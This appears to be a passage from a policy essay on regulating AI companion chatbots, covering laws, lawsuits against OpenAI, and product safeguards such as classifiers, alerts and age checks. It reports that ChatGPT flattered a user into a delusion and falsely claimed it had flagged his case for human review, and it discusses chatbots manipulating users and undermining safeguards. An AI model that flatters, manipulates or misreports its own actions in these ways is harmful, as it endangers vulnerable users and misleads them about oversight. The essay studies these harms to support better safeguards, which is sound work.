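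A regulator could also recall companions already on the market. The recall could be a software update that changes or disables a harmful feature, as carmakers already do with connected cars. Bernstein argues that many proposed "bans" on companions for children are really recalls, because the product could return once it met the standard. Companies would have to report harmful effects and changes in how people use their products, such as how many hours they spend on them.

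Bernstein argues that a company that makes its companion less addictive loses users to rivals, so companies can afford safety only if a rule binds them all. The GPT-4o backlash partly supports this, because OpenAI restored the model within days after users protested its removal. But OpenAI retired the model six months later despite further protests, which suggests that a large company can sometimes withstand the pressure.

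Others have called for similar measures. Prinstein (2025), the American Psychological Association's chief of psychology, told a Senate subcommittee that lawmakers should not wait for long-term studies before protecting young people. An open letter in Psychiatric Times (2025) called for independent safety tests before launch, legal liability for psychological injury and long-term memory that is off by default. *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen’s Friend*, in Issues in Science and Technology, called for a federal strategy centred on public health. Nicholas Peoples, an emergency doctor, told Futurism that the GPT-5 launch had prompted him to write about the problem. He and Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby asked in the journal NEJM AI whether public health can rely on companies under pressure to keep users engaged.

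Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws' common themes are disclosure, protection of minors, responses to crises and false claims to be a licensed professional. Approval before launch is not among them.

Ambrose rejects the public-health approach. The research does not show that chatbots cause harm on the scale of cigarettes, so Ambrose considers "addiction" to be the wrong word and bans to be the wrong remedy. Age checks would also threaten adults' privacy, and limits on content or time could violate free-speech rights. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) adds that bans would cut young people off from support available at any hour, and Reason's *Lawmakers Want To Shield Kids From AI Chatbots* (2025) warns that restrictions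 could put more children at risk.

Ambrose is right that no study of chatbots comes close to the decades of research linking smoking to lung cancer. Bernstein says that heavy, long-term use increases loneliness, but the MIT and OpenAI trial found only a correlation between the two. The weak evidence of harm does not show that chatbots are safe, however, and Ambrose does support crisis referrals, parental controls and more research.

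Ambrose's defence of sycophancy is less convincing. It relies on the finding by Cheng and colleagues that people prefer models that flatter them, even when the advice is bad. Smokers also preferred cigarettes that delivered more nicotine, so preferring a product doesn't show that it is good for the user. Bernstein cites the same study as evidence of danger. The experiment supports Bernstein's reading, because the people who liked the flattering chatbot better also became less willing to repair a real relationship.

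The two sides also disagree about which products a law should cover. Ambrose wants lawmakers to distinguish companion chatbots from general ones such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not design for companionship. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services considers that distinction meaningless for policy, because the risks come from the technology and its design, whatever the label. The mourning for GPT-4o supports the division's view, because GPT-4o was a general assistant that people also used to write code and emails.

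It would be difficult to approve chatbots the way regulators approve drugs and medical devices. Drugs take about nine years to reach the market and devices about seven, according to Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025). OpenAI replaced or updated ChatGPT's everyday model several times in the year after GPT-5's launch. A trial long enough to show whether a companion chatbot displaces friendships could easily outlast the model it was testing. The ZYN order suggests a more workable arrangement, in which a company gets permission for a fixed period and must keep studying how people actually use the product.

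## Which safeguards do not depend on what the chatbot says?

In May 2025 ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, that the fate of the world depended on his mathematical discovery. The conversation grew to more than a million words over about 300 hours, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), a report in Fortune. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analysed the record with Brooks's permission. Many of the changes he recommends in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) concern the service around the chatbot rather than the wording of its replies.

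### What OpenAI's own tools found

OpenAI built a set of classifiers for its research with MIT and released them publicly. Adler ran them on Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness.

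One extreme record can't show how often the classifiers would flag ordinary conversations. ChatGPT might agree just as steadily with someone formatting a spreadsheet, but it would be unlikely to keep telling that person how unique they are.

Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". To act on it in time, OpenAI would have had to do four things:

1. Run the classifiers during the conversation, not months later.
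2. Add up the results across the whole account, because a single agreeable reply means little.
3. Decide what should happen at a given level, such as a switch to a more cautious model, a pause or a review by a person.
4. Employ people who know how to respond to a user with a delusion.

OpenAI already does something similar for other dangers. Its *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that scan what users write and do for signs of rule-breaking or harmful activity. The company then assesses the flagged account or conversation. But the prohibited uses it lists are things like threats, weapons development and illicit activity, and a man who believes he has made a great discovery is doing none of these.

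A monitor can also look for attachment. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025), a feasibility study, had a Claude model check each message for signs that the user was forming a one-sided relationship with the chatbot. The model read the earlier conversation each time, so it could detect a pattern that no single reply would reveal. Rereading that history for every message would be expensive in a conversation as long as Brooks's.

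### Who would respond to the flags?

Human review is hard at this scale. Suppose a detector caught 90% of the users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of everyone else. With a billion weekly users, 0.07% of whom show such signs by OpenAI's estimate, it would flag about 1.6 million accounts a week, and six in ten would be false alarms. At ten minutes per account, OpenAI would need nearly 6,800 full-time reviewers.

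OpenAI could shorten the queue by looking first at how long people use ChatGPT. Brooks averaged more than ten hours a day for several weeks, which the company could have noticed without reading his messages. A filter based on hours would still flag programmers who work with ChatGPT all day, and it would miss people whose delusions grow in short conversations.

Brooks also reported the problem himself, so OpenAI did not have to detect it or intrude on his privacy. He told the support team that the experience had severely affected him psychologically, and he offered to share the transcripts. OpenAI replied by explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him. He asked for the case to go to the safety or legal team and received another generic message. A third attempt was no more successful. Adler acknowledges that the support team handles an enormous volume of questions and that many of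 its staff are not equipped to help people in crisis.

By then Brooks had realised that ChatGPT was feeding his delusions, so a better answer would mainly have protected other users. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since strengthened safeguards and begun encouraging breaks in long sessions.

### What each safeguard acts on

The table shows which factor in the formula for total harm each product-level safeguard mainly lowers.

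| Safeguard | Factor it mainly lowers | Main cost in privacy or access |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminders | Risky exchanges per user | Interruptions for people who are well |
| Age checks | Users | Proof of age, and adults wrongly restricted |
| Parental controls | Risky exchanges per user | Less privacy for teenagers |
| Alerts to a trusted contact | Harm per failed reply | Another person learns of a crisis |
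| Limits on memory or session length | Risky exchanges and the share of replies that fail | Interrupted work and lost history |
| Detection across an account | None directly, but it can trigger the others | Constant scanning of private conversations |
| Human review | Harm per failed reply | Strangers read what users confided |
| Monitoring after release | None directly, but it guides later fixes | Collection of sensitive health data |

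### Reminders and limits

Break reminders are the easiest safeguard to add and probably among the weakest. A reminder every three hours could have reached Brooks about 100 times during his 300 hours with ChatGPT. There is no good evidence that such messages make heavy users stop.

The evidence for enforced breaks is a little better. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely, but the researchers paid them and blocked access. A company could similarly limit session length, but this would frustrate people in the middle of long tasks, and anyone determined to continue could open another app.

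Adler's milder suggestion is that chatbots encourage users to end a long session and start a new one, because safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. The replays in *DelusionEval* support this, but in the experiment with "Lee", two newer models became safer when they could see the earlier conversation. A new session could therefore hide warning signs from the chatbot along with its past mistakes. Passing the new session a short note of those signs might solve this, but OpenAI's safety summaries don't yet cover delusion.

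Limits on memory raise the same problem, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests they would do little against dependence. Users can also work around such limits, as some did by using rituals and coded messages to preserve "their" chatbot's memory.

### Age checks

A company can ask users for their age, estimate it from their behaviour or require proof such as a driving licence. Estimation is less intrusive than proof but makes more mistakes. OpenAI's system took minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Keegan describes in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. Those minors would get the adult version. Adults whom the system mistakes for minors have to prove their age to lift the restrictions.

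An age check can decide which output-level safeguards apply instead of shutting young people out. OpenAI, for example, gives users under 18 a version with stricter rules. A check used this way protects young people only as well as the stricter version does, and it does nothing for adults such as Brooks.

Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, support age checks but warn that children may already rely on a chatbot when a new rule takes it away. They want companies to introduce restrictions gradually and give notice.

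### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

An alert to a contact the user has named can help even after the chatbot has given a bad reply, because that person can visit, call a doctor or stay with the user. But it can fail at several steps. Suppose one in five people who reach a crisis has named a contact, the detector catches 70% of those people's crises, and half of the contacts alerted manage to help. Alerts would then help 7% of people in crisis.

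These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown. OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement from families" with its parental controls in February 2026, but did not say how many had linked their accounts or what happened after an alert. No alert arrived in the outside test, which is a reason to doubt the detection step.

The Virginia legislature's technology commission, JCOTS, proposes that accounts for minors start with the strictest settings, which parents could then loosen. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026) also proposes switching off romantic and sexual features for minors by default. Strict defaults protect children whose parents never open the settings page, but only if those children have minors' accounts.

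Alerts also have drawbacks for users. A teenager whose trouble is at home may stop confiding in anything that reports to a parent. OpenAI has also proposed involving emergency services when it can't reach a parent, according to Fraser and colleagues. Contacting the authorities is riskier than alerting a parent. Alex Taylor, a man with serious mental illness, believed he had found a conscious being inside ChatGPT. In April 2025 his father called the police, hoping to get him a psychiatric evaluation. Police shot Taylor dead after he reportedly charged at them with a knife, Nolan writes. Automated referrals would lead to more encounters between police and people in crisis.

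### Monitoring harm after release

A company that monitors harm after release looks not only for bad replies but also for hospital visits, complaints and changes in people's lives. Such monitoring would help most with dependence, which can grow through replies that each seem harmless.

Companies have a reason to publish selectively. Adler, quoted in Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, warns that they tend to share information suggesting "they are on top of mental health impacts". Outsiders can make a rough check using WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations whose users agreed to release them. Researchers at OpenAI used tests built on WildChat to predict how often three GPT-5 models misbehaved in real use, and the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average.

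That is accurate enough to show that a company's figures are ten times too low, but not to show whether a new model is 50% worse than the last. The conversations also date from April 2023 to May 2024, before most of the reported delusional spirals.

JCOTS suggests that Virginia require companies to report adverse incidents and collect data from local services on mental health crises linked to technology. Fraser and colleagues say coroners could record whether a chatbot played a part in a suicide. These records would help, but like the Nashville hospital notes, they would include only the cases in which someone asked about chatbots.

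### What the laws require

By the end of July 2026, 16 US states had passed chatbot laws, according to JCOTS. Many focus on minors, partly because a White House order discouraging state AI laws made an exception for child safety. The table compares two of the state laws with rules elsewhere.

| Rules | On replies | On design or accountability | Data required |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Plan for handling suicidal users; no sexually explicit material for minors | Break reminders for minors every three hours; injured users can sue | Yearly reports, including the number of crisis referrals |
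| New York's companion law | Plan for handling suicidal users | Notice every three hours that the chatbot is not human | None |
| Australia's online safety code | Limits on self-harm, violent and sexual material | Risk assessments, age checks for high-risk services, complaints system, safety staff | Yearly compliance reports |
| China's draft rules (December 2025) | No encouragement of suicide or emotional manipulation | Reminder after two hours; human takeover in a suicidal crisis; checks for dependence | Safety assessments from large services |
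| EU AI Act | No manipulation that causes significant harm | Notice that the user is dealing with AI | Reports of serious incidents from makers of the most powerful general models |

The plans for suicidal users and the limits on content apply mainly to single replies. The reminders, age checks and risk assessments regulate design or hold the company accountable. The EU's incident reports come closest to providing data on outcomes because they cover deaths and serious harm to health, but they depend on someone linking the harm to a chatbot and can't show how common such harm is.

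California's reports will be less useful for measuring outcomes, because a rise in crisis referrals could mean that more users are in trouble or that the chatbot has become better at detecting them. The first reports are not due until July 2027. None of these laws requires companies to track how users' behaviour changes over time, as the FDA required of ZYN's maker.

The California and New York laws also differ in which chatbots they cover. New York exempts tools "primarily designed and marketed for" purposes such as efficiency or research, so it isn't clear whether its law applies to ChatGPT. California exempts only systems used solely for such purposes, and Fraser and colleagues conclude that its law seems to cover ChatGPT. JCOTS is less certain, noting that the long list of exemptions might let mainstream companies avoid the law. Several advocacy groups withdrew their support for the California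 bill after the legislature changed it at the industry's request.

Notices that a chatbot isn't human probably have little effect, because people can become attached to something they know is a machine. But they cost little to add and may help a few users.

Fraser and colleagues consider Australia's code the best balanced of the approaches they compare. The industry drafts it, but a regulator approves and enforces it, with fines of up to nearly A$50 million. It also covers websites that distribute models for download, such as Hugging Face. But it contains few rules about unhealthy relationships with chatbots. The three researchers disclose that one of them is an honorary adviser to the regulator.

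They find the opposite weakness in OpenAI's voluntary measures. These address emotional reliance more directly than these laws do, but nobody outside the company can enforce them. They propose a general duty of care, which would require companies to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests. Such a duty could cover a chatbot that gradually replaces someone's friends without breaking any specific rule. Companies would object that they couldn't know in advance what the duty required.

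Congress had not passed any chatbot law by August 2026, though the House had passed the KIDS Act, which would require crisis information and break reminders for minors. The GUARD Act would ban minors from AI companions and require age verification. The CHATBOT Act would stop companies from advertising chatbots as licensed professionals. Of these bills, only the SAFE BOTs Act would measure outcomes, through a four-year federal study of how chatbots affect children's mental health. It would also stop states from passing their own laws on the same matters, so they could lose the power to act before the study ended.

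### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On 3 February 2026 a California judge combined 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, including one by Brooks, into a single proceeding. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026), the judge found that the cases were complex and suitable for joint handling, but did not rule on whether ChatGPT had harmed anyone. OpenAI supported combining the cases, while the plaintiffs in two of them opposed it.

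The San Francisco proceeding against OpenAI, before Judge Ethan Schulman, had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter rules of product liability. It has also asked people to reserve judgment, since first filings often leave out many of the circumstances.

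The plaintiffs allege, but have not proved, that OpenAI made ChatGPT a dangerous product by combining memory of intimate details, human-like empathy, flattery, pressure to keep talking and constant availability. Researchers suspect nearly the same features of causing dependence, though the experiments support this better for flattery than for memory.

The newest lawsuits also concern missing safeguards. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after he wrote about suicide. Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents all three.

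On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, following one by Florida in June. They mainly allege that the company claimed its products were safe when they were not, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). As examples of misleading reassurance, the states cite OpenAI's safety pledges and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings of its app. The US government's case against the tobacco companies also depended on what sellers told the public about risk.

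An earlier case suggests how courts might treat a chatbot's design. When the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide, sued Character.AI, the company argued that free-speech law protected its chatbot's output and that product liability does not apply to a service. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) sets out both defences. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas in its output. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. If other courts make the same distinction, it may be easier to hold a company responsible for a missing age check than for a particular sentence its chatbot produced.

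The European Union's revised product liability rules treat software as a product and allow compensation for medically recognised psychological harm. They apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

The lawsuits may also produce evidence that no regulator has demanded. The plaintiffs expect to obtain terabytes of OpenAI's data, and much of what the public knows about light cigarettes came from tobacco companies' own papers. But a court can keep such material confidential, and the parties can settle before anyone else sees it.

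### Would these measures weaken as chatbots become more persuasive?

A chatbot can undermine a safeguard by giving users false information about it. After Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him, he told it to report the conversation to OpenAI. It claimed it had, and later said the case was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". ChatGPT could not request a review or check whether anyone had flagged the conversation. Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added this feature.

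A user who believes that staff are already investigating has less reason to contact them, though Brooks did so anyway. Adler recommends giving the chatbot an up-to-date list of its own features and testing whether it describes them honestly. Both measures apply to what the chatbot says, so even a safeguard outside the conversation, such as contacting staff, may depend on what the chatbot says about it.

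Safeguards that rely on the user's cooperation are the most vulnerable to a more persuasive chatbot. A user can ignore a break reminder or ask the chatbot whether to take it seriously. An alert to a trusted contact may leave that person arguing against the chatbot. If the woman who skipped her sister's birthday dinner had named her sister as a contact, the sister would have to convince the woman that something was wrong, while the chatbot could answer every point at any hour. A sister may do better than the strangers whom AI out-persuaded in the British experiments, unless the chatbot has already encouraged the user to distrust her.

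A fixed limit on session length and a count of hours used work the same way however persuasive the chatbot is. Chatbots that are better at building relationships could still weaken these measures, because people who are more attached to a chatbot have a stronger reason to open a second account or lie about their age. Data on outcomes would become more valuable as models improve, since they can reveal harm from persuasive replies that a grader would approve.

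Persuasion can also help the user. Brooks built up his delusion with ChatGPT and broke out of it with help from Google's Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from the same year, did badly in *DelusionEval*, but there it had to continue another chatbot's conversation. A second opinion from a chatbot that was not involved in the delusion may therefore be a useful safeguard, and it could become more effective as models become more persuasive.
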